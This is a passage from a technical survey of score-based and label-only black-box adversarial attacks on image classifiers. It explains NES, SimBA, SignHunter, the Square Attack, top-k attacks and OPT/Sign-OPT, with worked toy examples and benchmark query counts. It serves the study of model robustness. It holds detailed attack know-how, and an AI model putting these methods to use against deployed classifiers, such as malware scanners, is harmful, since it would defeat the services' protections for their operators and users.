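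Other papers use the estimate with new kinds of model. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) applies it to text recognition, where a full-resolution page has too many pixels to test one by one. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) uses NES with paired probes to slow down services that answer questions about images. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) feeds the estimates of six older attacks, including NES and the bandit method, into a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. At every query, this attack takes its target class from the attacked model's prediction rather than fixing one in advance.

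## Searching with scores but without a gradient

An attacker who sees scores doesn't have to estimate a gradient. They can change the image, query the model, and keep the change only if the target class's score rises. When the changes are chosen at random, this is *random search*, an optimisation method from the 1960s. Every query tests an image that can become the next starting point, whereas NES uses most of its queries on probes that it then discards.

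### What the score adds to a query

In the toy model with two input values, the margin was $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$. Suppose the attacker only tries changes of 0.12 up or down to each value, and starts from (−0.12, 0.12), where the margin is −1.54. Flipping the first change raises the margin to −0.82. The label stays the same, but the attacker can see that the margin rose, so they keep the flip. Flipping the second change then raises the margin to +0.14, and the attack succeeds.

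The advantage of seeing scores rather than only the label grows quickly with the number of choices the attack must make. Suppose an image is divided into 40 blocks and the target class is behind by 1. Perturbing a block adds 0.05 to the target's margin if the sign is right and subtracts 0.05 if it is wrong, so the attack needs 31 right signs. Starting from random signs, an attacker who sees the margin can flip one block at a time and keep each flip that raises it. This typically takes about 22 flips and never more than 40. An attacker who sees only the label and guesses whole patterns needs about 2,900 guesses on average, because a failed guess doesn't reveal how close it came. Practical label-only attacks avoid this by starting from an image that already has the target label.

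Real attacks also progress in small steps. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) tracked the loss during an untargeted attack on some of the harder images. The loss fell over hundreds of queries, and a single update rarely lowered it much. The attack stops at the first misclassification, so the predicted label stayed the same at every update but the last.

### One direction at a time

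The simplest attack of this kind is SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1. In each round, they draw an unused direction at random, add a small multiple of it to the image, and query the model. If the target class's probability rises, they keep the change. If not, they try subtracting the same amount, and if that fails too, they drop the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) explains that updates take so few queries because SimBA needs only the sign of each slope, so the change made to test a direction can also serve as the update.

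SimBA suits the L2 norm because its steps are perpendicular, so after $T$ kept steps of size $s$ the total change has length $s\sqrt{T}$. An L2 bound of 5 allows 625 kept steps of size 0.2. It allows about 27,800 of size 0.03, but each of those changes the image less.

Each direction can be one colour value of one pixel, or a smooth cosine pattern that spreads over the whole image. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a random low-frequency pattern lowered the correct class's probability 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for single pixels. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to improve on the cosine patterns with directions extracted from known adversarial examples, but the results were about the same. This suggests that a single fixed set of directions can't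 do much better.

The targeted test used 1,000 images, random target classes and ResNet-50. SimBA with single pixels reached every target, with a mean of 7,899 queries and an average L2 length of 9.53. SimBA with cosine patterns reached 96.5 per cent of targets, with a mean of 8,824 queries and an average length of 7.04. Its median was lower, at 4,854 queries against 7,038 for single pixels, so it needs fewer queries on most images but fails on a few. The NES attack reached 98.7 per cent of targets, with a mean of 20,614 queries. SimBA had no norm bound in this test, so these are not success rates within a bound.

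SimBA never uses a direction twice, which is a weakness under a fixed bound because it can't undo a step that turns out to be a poor use of the available length. In an untargeted test with an L2 bound of 5, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once the changes reached the bound.

### Why solutions lie at corners

Under an L-infinity bound, the attacker can narrow the search before making any queries. The margin is approximately linear for small changes, so, as in the argument for signed steps, the best change is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin. This is a corner of the box regardless of the sizes of the slopes. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient therefore knows to change each value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, and only has to find the signs. There is no reason to make a smaller change,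 because every change within the bound is equally acceptable. For a pixel already close to black or white, the valid range can limit the change to less than $\varepsilon$.

Moon, An and Song (2019) make this argument in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. To test it, they ran projected gradient descent to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network, and most of the perturbation's values ended at $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Results on ImageNet were similar. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because signed steps push any value whose slope keeps its sign to the limit anyway. A network is also only roughly linear, so the best point could lie inside the box. Restricting the search to corners is reasonable, but the argument does not prove that every solution is at a corner.

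### Choosing the signs in blocks

The box of allowed perturbations for an image with 150,528 values has $2^{150{,}528}$ corners, so the attacker has to set many signs at once. Moon and colleagues begin with 192 blocks, each 32 by 32 pixels in one colour, and set every block to $-\varepsilon$. The attacker measures how much the target class's log-probability would rise if each block moved to $+\varepsilon$, which takes one query per block, and sorts the blocks by this gain. Flipping one block can change the gains of the others, so the attacker measures the top block again before flipping it. If its gain is positive and still the largest, the attacker flips it. If another block now has a larger recorded gain, the top block goes back into the list with its new value. The attacker then makes a second pass, using the same rule to move blocks back to $-\varepsilon$. After that, the attacker splits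 each block into four and continues the search on the finer grid.

Measuring only the top block again is safe if a block's gain never grows as other blocks flip. This holds in the linear model, where the gain of a block $B$ is always $2\varepsilon\sum_{i \in B} g_i$. It can fail in general. Moon and colleagues give an example with two inputs in which the gain from one flip rises from 0.57 to 1.43 after the other flip. This seems to matter little in practice. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, flipping blocks in order of gain raised the loss about as much as projected gradient descent with full access did, and adding the second pass raised it slightly more.

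SignHunter, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) present in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, does without the sorted list. It starts with one sign for each input value and flips all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values. A flip stays unless it makes the loss worse. If $s_i$ are the current signs, flipping a block $B$ changes the linearised margin by

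$$-2\varepsilon \sum_{i \in B} s_i g_i,$$

so the flip stays when the signs in the block are wrong on balance, with steep slopes counting for more. Suppose all slopes are equally steep, and the signs are right in the first half of the list and wrong in the second. SignHunter then needs three queries to correct them all, while flipping single values would take $n + 1$.

A full pass down to single values recovers every gradient sign of a linear function, so it does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method. On Inception v3, however, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say such a pass takes 536,406 queries. Their budget was 10,000, so on ImageNet the attack relies on coarse blocks.

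On real images, the advantage of flipping blocks over estimating the gradient probably comes from neighbouring pixels, whose slopes often share a sign, so their effects add up within a block. If the signs were unrelated and all slopes equally steep, SignHunter and NES would do about equally well, each achieving about 17 per cent of the largest possible gain with 25,000 queries on Inception v3. Flipping blocks also takes less tuning. SignHunter has no settings, and the combinatorial attack has only the initial block size, while attacks that estimate the gradient need a step size and a sampling width that suit a model the attacker has never seen.

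An L2 ball has no corners, so the argument doesn't apply to it. SignHunter handles an L2 bound by searching the corners of the largest box that fits inside the ball, where every value changes by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. On MNIST with an L2 bound of 3, it changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.11, although the bound would also allow changing ten pixels by 0.9 each. In the linear model, restricting the search to the box loses nothing if all slopes are equally steep, but loses a great deal if a few pixels matter much more than the rest.

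### Random squares

The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues also stays at the corners, but without a fixed grid. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random choice of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ per colour. In each round, it picks a square at a random position, sets the change to each colour in the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, and queries the model once. It keeps the square only if the loss falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 1 per cent of the image in the targeted attack. A later square can overwrite an earlier one, so the attack can revise earlier changes.

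The researchers justify the square shape by the small square filters in the first layer of a convolutional network. A change can affect a filter most when it covers the filter completely. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions, inside a 3 by 12 strip in 10, and usually in none among 36 scattered pixels. In an untargeted test on ResNet-50, the attack averaged 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

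Large moves also make the attack less sensitive to rounding in the scores. In the earlier example, with 150,528 values whose slopes were all 0.001 in size, a pair of NES probes typically shifted the margin by about 0.0008. With a bound of 0.05, changing a 22-by-22-pixel square moves about 700 values by 0.1 each. This typically shifts the margin by about 0.003 if the signs of the slopes are unrelated, and can shift it by up to 0.07 if they agree.

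For L2 bounds, the Square Attack picks two windows and removes the existing change from one, which lets it make a larger change in the other without exceeding the bound. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the L2 version on an MNIST network whose local gradients are misleading, using untargeted attacks and a bound of 2.5. The network still classified 36 per cent of the images correctly after projected gradient descent with 100 random starts, but only 2.4 per cent after the Square Attack. SimBA and SignHunter, which also avoid gradients, left 75.8 and 94.9 per cent correct, so avoiding gradients is not enough by itself to make an attack effective.

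### Which score has to rise

A rise in the target class's probability is not always progress. If truck goes from 8.7 to 9.0 per cent while cat goes from 64.4 to 68.0, truck's margin falls from −2.00 to −2.02. SimBA would keep this change, but a search that follows the margin would reject it.

The untargeted Square Attack uses a margin loss, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this loss wasted queries in targeted attacks, so they switched to cross-entropy, which takes all the rival classes into account at once. They suspect that with the margin loss the strongest rival keeps changing, so that one update pushes cat down and lets fox rise, the next does the reverse, and the two partly cancel. Carlini and Wagner had found the margin loss better than cross-entropy for an attack with full access to the model. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) used the margin loss for a targeted Square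 Attack on CIFAR-100, but acknowledged that cross-entropy could make the attack stronger.

### Results for targeted attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared targeted attacks on Inception v3, with target classes chosen at random for the Square Attack. They allowed up to 100,000 queries under an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and up to 60,000 under an L2 bound of 5.

| Norm | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
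|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Bandit method | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| L-infinity | SignHunter | 98.9% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| L-infinity | Combinatorial attack | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| L2 | Bandit method | 75.5% | 20,489 | 17,122 |
| L2 | SimBA, cosine patterns | 74.5% | 30,576 | 30,180 |
| L2 | Square Attack | 66.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

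Under the L-infinity bound, the three attacks that search among corners need at most about a third as many queries as the bandit method. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the researchers tested SignHunter on only 100 images and took the figures for the bandit method and the combinatorial attack from another paper. But Moon and colleagues got similar results when they tested each method on the same 1,000 images and targets, with the same model, bound and query budget. Their attack succeeded on 99.9 per cent of the images with a mean of 7,485 queries, NES on 99.7 per cent with 16,284, and the bandit method on 92.3 per cent with 26,421. The bandit method had easily beaten NES in untargeted attacks, so rankings from untargeted attacks don't always hold for targeted ones.

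Under the L2 bound, gradient estimation is competitive with search that uses no gradient. The bandit method reached more targets than the Square Attack, which had a slightly lower mean query count, but over fewer images. The advantage of searching without a gradient therefore seems to depend largely on the corners of the L∞ ball.

The best-known query counts for these methods are much lower because they are for untargeted attacks. SignHunter needed 12 queries on average on MNIST, and the Square Attack needed 197 on Inception v3 with the same bound of 0.05. The Square Attack needed 23 times as many queries to reach a random target.

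### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use these attacks as baselines and components. *Superpixel Attack* (2025), which divides the image into regions according to its contents, discusses the combinatorial attack, the Square Attack and SignHunter as its predecessors, and notes that the Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, a well-known collection of attacks. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* builds six attacks into its diffusion process, including SimBA, the Square Attack and SignHunter. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), the Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it changed them much more than the paper's own method did, as expected of an attack that uses the full bound from the first query. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale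 Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, consider it under-explored how the choice of optimiser affects score-based attacks.

In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) tested two of the attacks on five ImageNet networks with a tighter L-infinity bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. In untargeted attacks of up to 10,000 rounds on 100 images, the Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 81 to 100 per cent of the images, depending on the network, and SimBA on 43 to 85 per cent. The Square Attack succeeded on every image against a vision transformer, which does not rely on stacks of small filters, so the filter argument can't fully explain why squares work.

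Tariolle and Yger also aimed both attacks at a randomly chosen class. The Square Attack's success rate fell from 81 per cent without a target to 53 per cent with one, and SimBA's fell from 43 to 14 per cent. Their attacks stop at any misclassification, so the share of images that reached the chosen class may be lower still. Aiming at whichever wrong class scored highest after a few rounds raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43 to 70 per cent, but an attacker who needs one particular class can't do this.

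## Attacks that see scores for only the top few classes

The attacks in the last two sections need the target class's score for the original image and for images close to it. Many services return scores for only the $k$ most likely classes, which seldom include a target chosen at random. If a model has 1,000 classes and returns scores for five, a random wrong class has a 4 in 999 chance (0.4 per cent) of being listed for the original image. The chance rises to about 20 per cent if the model returns 200 classes, which is the maximum Suya and colleagues give for Clarifai, an image recognition company.

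### What a missing score hides

In the cat example with $k = 2$, truck was missing from the list, but the attacker can still calculate an upper limit on its margin. Cat and fox leave 11.9 per cent for all the other classes, so truck's margin is at most log(0.119/0.644), or −1.69. This limit is a poor guide for the search, because shifting probability from cat to ship would raise it without making truck more likely. Ilyas and colleagues point out that some services return confidence values that do not sum to one, in which case the attacker can't calculate the limit.

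The problem does not arise for a classifier with only two classes, such as a malware scanner that returns its verdict with a probability, because the probability of one class gives the probability of the other. Untargeted attacks also avoid the problem, because the class whose score they need to lower stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. Suya and colleagues note that untargeted attacks designed for full scores therefore work without changes.

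The attacker can also choose the target from the classes on the list. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) describes an attack that starts from an input in which the model finds no object. The attacker lowers the score for "non-object" until that class drops off the list, then picks one of the classes now on the list and raises its score. This doesn't help an attacker who fixed the target in advance.

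### Starting from an image of the target class

To make the model label the cat picture a truck, the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts with a photograph of a truck. Truck is then the top class, so its score is visible, but the image is much too far from the cat picture. The attacker moves the image closer to the cat picture while keeping truck among the top few classes.

Let $x$ be the original image, $z_j$ the current image after $j$ rounds, and $T_k(z)$ the list of classes that the model returns for $z$. In principle, each round has two parts:

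$$\varepsilon_j = \min\{\varepsilon' : t \in T_k(\Pi_{\varepsilon'}(z_{j-1}))\}, \qquad z_j = \arg\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_j} F_t(z).$$

The attacker first finds the smallest box around the original into which they can project the current image without losing the target from the list. They then look for the image in that box with the highest target score. Solving either part exactly would take too many queries, so the algorithm approximates them with small steps:

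1. Take an image of the target class and clip it to a box around the original that allows each value to differ by up to 0.5.
2. Estimate the gradient of the target's score with NES, using 50 samples.
3. Move the image a step in the direction that raises the score, and clip it to the current box.
4. Check that the target is still on the list. If it is not, try shorter steps. If even the shortest allowed step fails, go back to the previous image and box, and try shrinking the box by half as much.
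5. If the target is still on the list, accept the new image, shrink the box by 0.001 and return to step 2. Stop when the box has reached the norm bound and the target is the top class.

Step 3 of the paper's pseudocode has a minus sign, which would lower the target's score, but according to the text, this step should raise it.

The first clip changes only the pixel values that differ between the two photographs by more than half the range. If this removes "truck" from the list of top classes, the attacker can start with a wider box or another truck photograph. A box that allows changes of up to 1, the full range, contains every valid image, so a starting point always exists if the attacker has one truck image that the model labels correctly.

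Shrinking the box from 0.5 to the norm bound of 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds, so the gradient estimates alone need at least 22,500 queries even if no step fails. Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, $k = 1$, and reached the target on 93.6 per cent of the images.

### Why the attack alternates

The toy model with two input values shows why the attacker can't just pull the image towards the original. Its margin is $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$. Suppose the starting image differs from the original by (0.5, 0.1), which gives a margin of +0.4. Suppose also that $k = 1$, so the target's score is visible only while the margin is positive, and that the score rises with the margin. Clipping the change to 0.4 lowers the margin to +0.1, and clipping it to 0.3 lowers it to −0.2, so the target's score is no longer visible. Clipping in smaller steps could reduce the limit only to about 0.37 before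 the same thing happened.

The attack gets much further if it raises the score after each contraction, here with signed steps of 0.1:

| Action | Largest change allowed | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.1) | +0.4 |
| Shrink the box | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.1) | +0.1 |
| Raise the score | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | +0.5 |
| Shrink the box | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | +0.2 |
| Raise the score | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.1) | +0.6 |
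| Shrink the box | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.1) | +0.3 |
| Raise the score | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | +0.7 |
| Shrink the box | 0.12 | (0.12, −0.12) | +0.14 |

The last row is the point that the attack with full access reached under a bound of 0.12. The starting image's second value was on the wrong side of the original's, and only the steps that raised the score could correct this. In a real network the boundary of the target class is curved, and the path can get stuck before it reaches the bound.

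Raising the target's score also increases the margin available for the next contraction. In the earlier example with 150,528 values whose slopes were all 0.001 in size, shrinking the box by 0.001 can lower the margin by as much as 0.15, because every value may move in the harmful direction at once. A random NES probe of width 0.001 typically shifts the margin by less than 0.001. If the margin is large enough to keep the target in the top few classes after a contraction, the probes are therefore unlikely to push it out.

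A longer list makes the attack easier because the target can drop to second or fifth place during the attack and need only be first at the end. With $k \ge 2$, any list that includes the target also includes its strongest rival, so the attacker can also calculate the exact margin from the two probabilities. With $k = 1$, the attacker sees only the target's probability $p$ and knows that the margin is at least $\log(p/(1-p))$.

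### What label-only attacks have in common with this one

Checking that the target class is still on the top-$k$ list doesn't require a score. With $k = 1$, an attacker who sees only the predicted label can still make this check, but loses the gradient estimate used to raise the target's score.

Label-only attacks therefore commonly start with an image in the target class and move it closer to the original without leaving that class. The attacker has both images and can calculate the distance between them, so the attacker needs queries only to check whether a closer image still has the target label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, works this way. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes it as a form of rejection sampling, in which the attacker proposes a random step and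 keeps it only if the label is still the target. The method is simple but slow, and according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* it can take hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good adversarial example. The Boundary Attack and the partial-information attack both appeared in December 2017, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge the similarity between them.

A well-chosen starting image can save queries in either kind of attack. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) searched the ImageNet validation set for the image of the target class closest to the original. They then used binary search to look for the decision boundary on the straight line between the two images, which typically took fewer than ten queries. Choosing the closest image takes no queries if the attacker trusts the images' labels.

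### A top-k attack that lost to a label-only attack

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for top-k scores, the partial-information attack. They call this surprising, given how common such feedback is. They adapted the Square Attack to test whether better methods would carry over to this setting.

Their version starts from a random image of the target class and moves it towards the original, using changes generated as in the Square Attack, while keeping the target among the top few classes. The main difficulty was deciding when to move closer. The NES attack, as they describe it, does so only once the loss passes a fixed threshold. The same rule made the adapted Square Attack even less effective, so they started with a threshold of 1 and halved it whenever ten iterations in a row failed to produce a useful image closer to the original.

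The experiment by Suya and colleagues was targeted and allowed up to 100,000 queries. The attacks that used scores saw only the top class and its confidence. Unless they state otherwise, Suya and colleagues use 100 ImageNet images and an L-infinity bound of 16/255 (about 0.063). The adapted Square Attack clearly beat the NES attack as the number of queries grew, and reached a success rate of more than 30 per cent. But at most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, which sees only the label. SignFlip comes from *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Its central idea is to flip the signs of a few randomly chosen entries of the change.

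Suya and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while attacks that see all the scores succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time. An attack that sees a single score would presumably fall in between. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* states the usual view that score-based attacks are generally stronger than label-only ones.

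### Why extra information can't hurt the best attacker

An attacker who receives scores can ignore them, so a label-only attack achieves the same results with the same queries whether or not the model returns scores. If $S(Q)$ is the highest success rate that any attack can achieve with $Q$ queries under a given norm bound, then

$$S_{\text{label}}(Q) \le S_{\text{top-}k}(Q) \le S_{\text{all}}(Q).$$

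The inequality applies to the best possible attacks, which may not exist yet. Published attacks can rank in any order, because each is only one way of using the feedback. When SignFlip beats the adapted Square Attack, it is because the latter uses its information badly, not because the score is worthless or misleading. SignFlip's success rate is a minimum for what attackers can achieve against a model that returns its top score, so an operator who tests such a model only with attacks designed for that setting may think it safer than it is.

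An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm is better can give each half of the query budget, and will then succeed on every image that either would have solved with that many queries. The argument doesn't require the scores to be accurate, as long as the label is. It also doesn't show how much the scores help, since the three success rates could be equal or far apart.

The adapted attack made poor use of the score, possibly because the Square Attack was designed to search a box of fixed size with the loss visible everywhere, and here it also had to shrink the box. The score may also be a poor guide to finding an image closer to the original, which is the attacker's goal. With $k = 1$, the current image already has the target label, and a higher score means that it lies further inside the target class. That helps only if it leads to a closer image, which SignFlip searches for directly.

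Brunner and colleagues report another case in which an attack with less information seemed to do better. Their label-only attack needed a median of 5,432 queries to reach a random target, compared with the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for NES with all the scores. However, the comparison is uneven because the label-only attack had a looser bound. NES could move each value by at most 0.05. The label-only attack had an L2 bound of 25.89, the length of a change that moves every value by 0.05, so it could make any change that NES could and many others. It also used a surrogate model, although the median without one was almost the same, at 5,485.

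### Later work on top-k feedback

Research on attacks that see only the label has continued, for example in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025). Papers with "top-k" in their titles often use the term for the attacker's goal rather than for what the attacker can see. *T_kML-AP* (2021) attacks models that assign several labels to a picture, and its targeted attack tries to replace all $k$ of them with chosen ones. Suya and colleagues suggest that its techniques might also help when the attacker sees scores for only the top $k$ classes.

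*GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also uses "top-k" to describe the attacker's goal, and its attack has access to the probabilities of all classes. It is still relevant because it combines scores with a method from label-only attacks. The attacker first follows estimated gradients from the original image into the target class, then searches back along a straight line to the decision boundary. There, the attacker tries random smooth patterns and weights each by how much it changes the target's probability, which gives a direction in which to look for a boundary point closer to the original. With a single target class, an L2 bound of 4 and 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 71.6 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images, against 35.5 per cent for the Square Attack. With 40,000 queries, the figures were 98.6 and 79.6 per cent. Part of this lead may come from the choice of norm, since the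 Square Attack also did worse than the bandit method in the earlier L2 comparison.

An attacker with top-k scores can't use the first stage of this attack, because the target's score is missing at the original image, but they could start from an image of the target class instead. The second stage should need only two scores. Close to the decision boundary, the target and the highest-scoring other class are the top two, so with $k = 2$ the attacker sees the target's score on both sides unless a third class overtakes it. With $k = 1$, they see it only for probes that the model classifies as the target. Suya and colleagues also propose adding the available score to label-only attacks, but their preliminary experiments suggest this is not straightforward.

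## Measuring distance to the target class from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can't see the effect of a change that doesn't cross the decision boundary. Gradient estimation and random search both need a quantity that varies with small changes, so the attacker has to compute one from labels. They can add noise to an image many times and count how often the target label appears, or measure how far they must move from the original in a given direction before the target label appears.

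### Counting noisy copies

Ilyas and colleagues chose the count. Their label-only attack starts from an image of the target class and shrinks the box around the original, as their attack on top-k scores does, but it needs a replacement for the missing score. If the model returns an ordered list of $k$ labels, an image $z$ gets the value

$$R(z) = k - \mathrm{rank}_t(z),$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_t(z)$ is the target's place on the list. With $k = 5$, first place is worth 4 and fifth place 0. An image whose list lacks the target has to get less than that, say −1. The *proxy score* is the average of this value over random noise:

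$$S(z) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(z + \mu u)], \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-1,1]^n.$$

If the model returns a single label, $R$ is 0 for truck and −1 for anything else, so the proxy score is the share of noisy copies that the model labels truck, minus 1. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this share is a sensible proxy because noise is less likely to move an image out of the target class when the image lies well inside it.

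The toy model with two input values, whose margin is $-0.7 + 3a - 4b$, shows how the count depends on the margin. Suppose the noise moves each value by up to 0.01. On the boundary, half of the copies get the label truck. For a margin $m$ between −0.01 and 0.01, the share is exactly $0.5 + 12.5m$, so the count changes linearly with the margin. When the margin is above 0.07 or below −0.07, all the copies get the same label, so the count, like the label itself, doesn't respond to small changes in the margin.

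On a real image, the count is informative only in a very thin strip near the boundary. In the earlier example with 150,528 values, each with a slope of size 0.001, noise at the strength Ilyas and colleagues used ($\mu = 0.001$) typically shifts the margin by about 0.0002, and an NES probe adds about 0.0004. A truck image with a margin of only 0.002 would therefore keep its label in practically every query, and the estimated gradient would be zero. The attack can then only shrink the box further, which brings the image back into the strip.

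### Sampling inside each gradient estimate

Every NES probe needs its own proxy score. With 50 noisy copies per score and 50 probes per gradient, one step takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries, or 5,000 if the probes are pairs. The attack that uses the top score needs 50 or 100 queries per step. Ilyas and colleagues report totals consistent with these counts. The median attack took 49,624 queries with the top score and 2.7 million with only the label, a ratio of 54. Both totals correspond to roughly 1,000 gradient estimates, so the label-only attack seems to take about as many steps, with about 50 times as many queries in each.

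Many of these queries are unnecessary. The error of the gradient estimate comes partly from the random choice of directions and partly from the randomness of each label. If these contribute $A$ and $B$ to the squared error of a single-query estimate, then 50 directions with 50 noisy copies each give a squared error of $A/50 + B/2500$. If the same 2,500 queries are used for 2,500 directions, with one noisy copy each, the squared error is $(A+B)/2500$. With the same number of queries, averaging many labels in one direction is therefore never better than trying new directions, and is usually much worse.

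### The boundary radius

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, measured distance instead. For a direction $d$ from the original image $x$, the *boundary radius* is

$$g(d) = \inf\{r > 0 : C(x + r d) = t\},$$

the shortest distance at which the model returns the target label. If the label never appears along that ray, the radius is infinite. Under the L2 norm, $d$ has length 1 and $g(d)$ is the Euclidean length of the change. Under the L-infinity norm, it is convenient to let every entry of $d$ be +1 or −1, so that $g(d)$ is the amount by which each value changes. In both cases the attack succeeds once it finds a direction whose radius is no larger than the norm bound.

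In the toy model, changing both values by $r$ in the direction (−1, −1) gives a margin of $-0.7 + r$, so the radius is 0.7. Flipping the first sign gives the direction (1, −1), where the margin is $-0.7 + 7r$ and the radius is 0.1. The attacker needs one query at the old radius to detect this improvement. The model labels the input changed by (0.7, −0.7) as truck, so the boundary in the new direction is closer than 0.7.

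The attacker then locates the boundary by binary search. Distance 0 gives cat and 0.7 gives truck, so the attacker queries the midpoint, 0.35, which also gives truck. The next query, at 0.175, gives truck again, but the one at 0.0875 does not, so a boundary lies between 0.0875 and 0.175. Each query halves the interval, and after ten queries it is 0.7/1,024, or about 0.0007, wide. The attacker keeps the upper end, which always has the target label.

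With many classes, a ray can enter the truck region, leave it and enter it again. Binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest. If it isn't, the model still labels the resulting image a truck, but the attacker overestimates the radius. When Cheng and colleagues know nothing about a direction, they therefore query points at equal steps along the ray until the target label appears, then use binary search. In a targeted attack, they can choose a direction that leads to an image of the target class, which limits how far they have to scan.

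### Estimating how the radius changes

The label jumps at the boundary, but the radius usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. It can do so even for models that have no gradient, such as the decision trees that Cheng and colleagues also attacked. Their attack, OPT, therefore treats the radius as the function to minimise and estimates its gradient by finite differences:

$$\hat g = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u,$$

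where $\theta$ is the current direction, which the attack rescales to length 1 whenever it measures a radius, $u$ is a random Gaussian probe, and $\beta$ is 0.005. OPT averages the estimates from 20 probes, turns the direction so as to reduce the radius, and tries several step sizes before settling on one.

This recovers nearly the same information as the scores would. If the original's margin is $-c$ and the margin's gradient $w$ is constant, the radius in a direction $d$ of length 1 is $c/(w \cdot d)$, provided that $w \cdot d$ is positive. Its gradient is

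$$\nabla g(d) = -\frac{c}{(w \cdot d)^2}\,\big[w - (w \cdot d)\,d\big].$$

The bracket contains the margin's gradient without its component along the ray. Moving against $\nabla g$ therefore turns the ray towards $w$, which is the best direction under an L2 bound.

Each radius must be accurate, though, because OPT subtracts two nearly equal radii. In the toy model, the Euclidean radius is 0.1414 in the direction (1, −1) and 0.1406 in the slightly better direction (1, −1.1). A binary search that stops at a tolerance of 0.001 could miss this difference of 0.0008. Each probe needs its own search, which takes tens of queries, so one gradient estimate takes several hundred.

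The targeted tests used 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the next class in the list as the target. On MNIST, OPT reduced the average L2 length of the perturbation to 1.77 with 57,741 queries. The Boundary Attack, the only earlier label-only attack in the comparison, reached 2.01 after 58,508 queries and 1.87 after 192,018. OPT had no clear advantage on CIFAR-10, where it averaged 0.230 after 186,753 queries and the Boundary Attack averaged 0.221 after 140,572.

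### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, made a gradient estimate much cheaper by asking only whether the radius grows or shrinks. The attacker turns the direction slightly and queries the model at the old distance. If the model returns the target label, the new radius is no larger than the old one, and if not, the attacker treats it as larger:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)\big) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } C\!\left(x + g(\theta)\dfrac{\theta + \beta u}{\|\theta + \beta u\|_2}\right) = t, \\ +1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

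In the last example, the point at distance 0.1414 along (1, −1.1) has a margin of about +0.004, so its label is truck. A single query therefore reveals an improvement that a coarse binary search could miss. The attacker must still measure the old radius accurately, but only once per step.

Sign-OPT repeats the test for 200 random directions, multiplies each direction by the resulting sign, and averages the products to estimate the gradient. It then turns the current direction, finds a suitable step size, and measures the new radius. Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried a variant that looks for a vector consistent with all 200 signs, but it performed about the same.

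Reducing each measurement to a sign costs surprisingly little accuracy. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives the expected squared cosine between the true gradient and an estimate from the signs along $q$ perpendicular random directions:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right).$$

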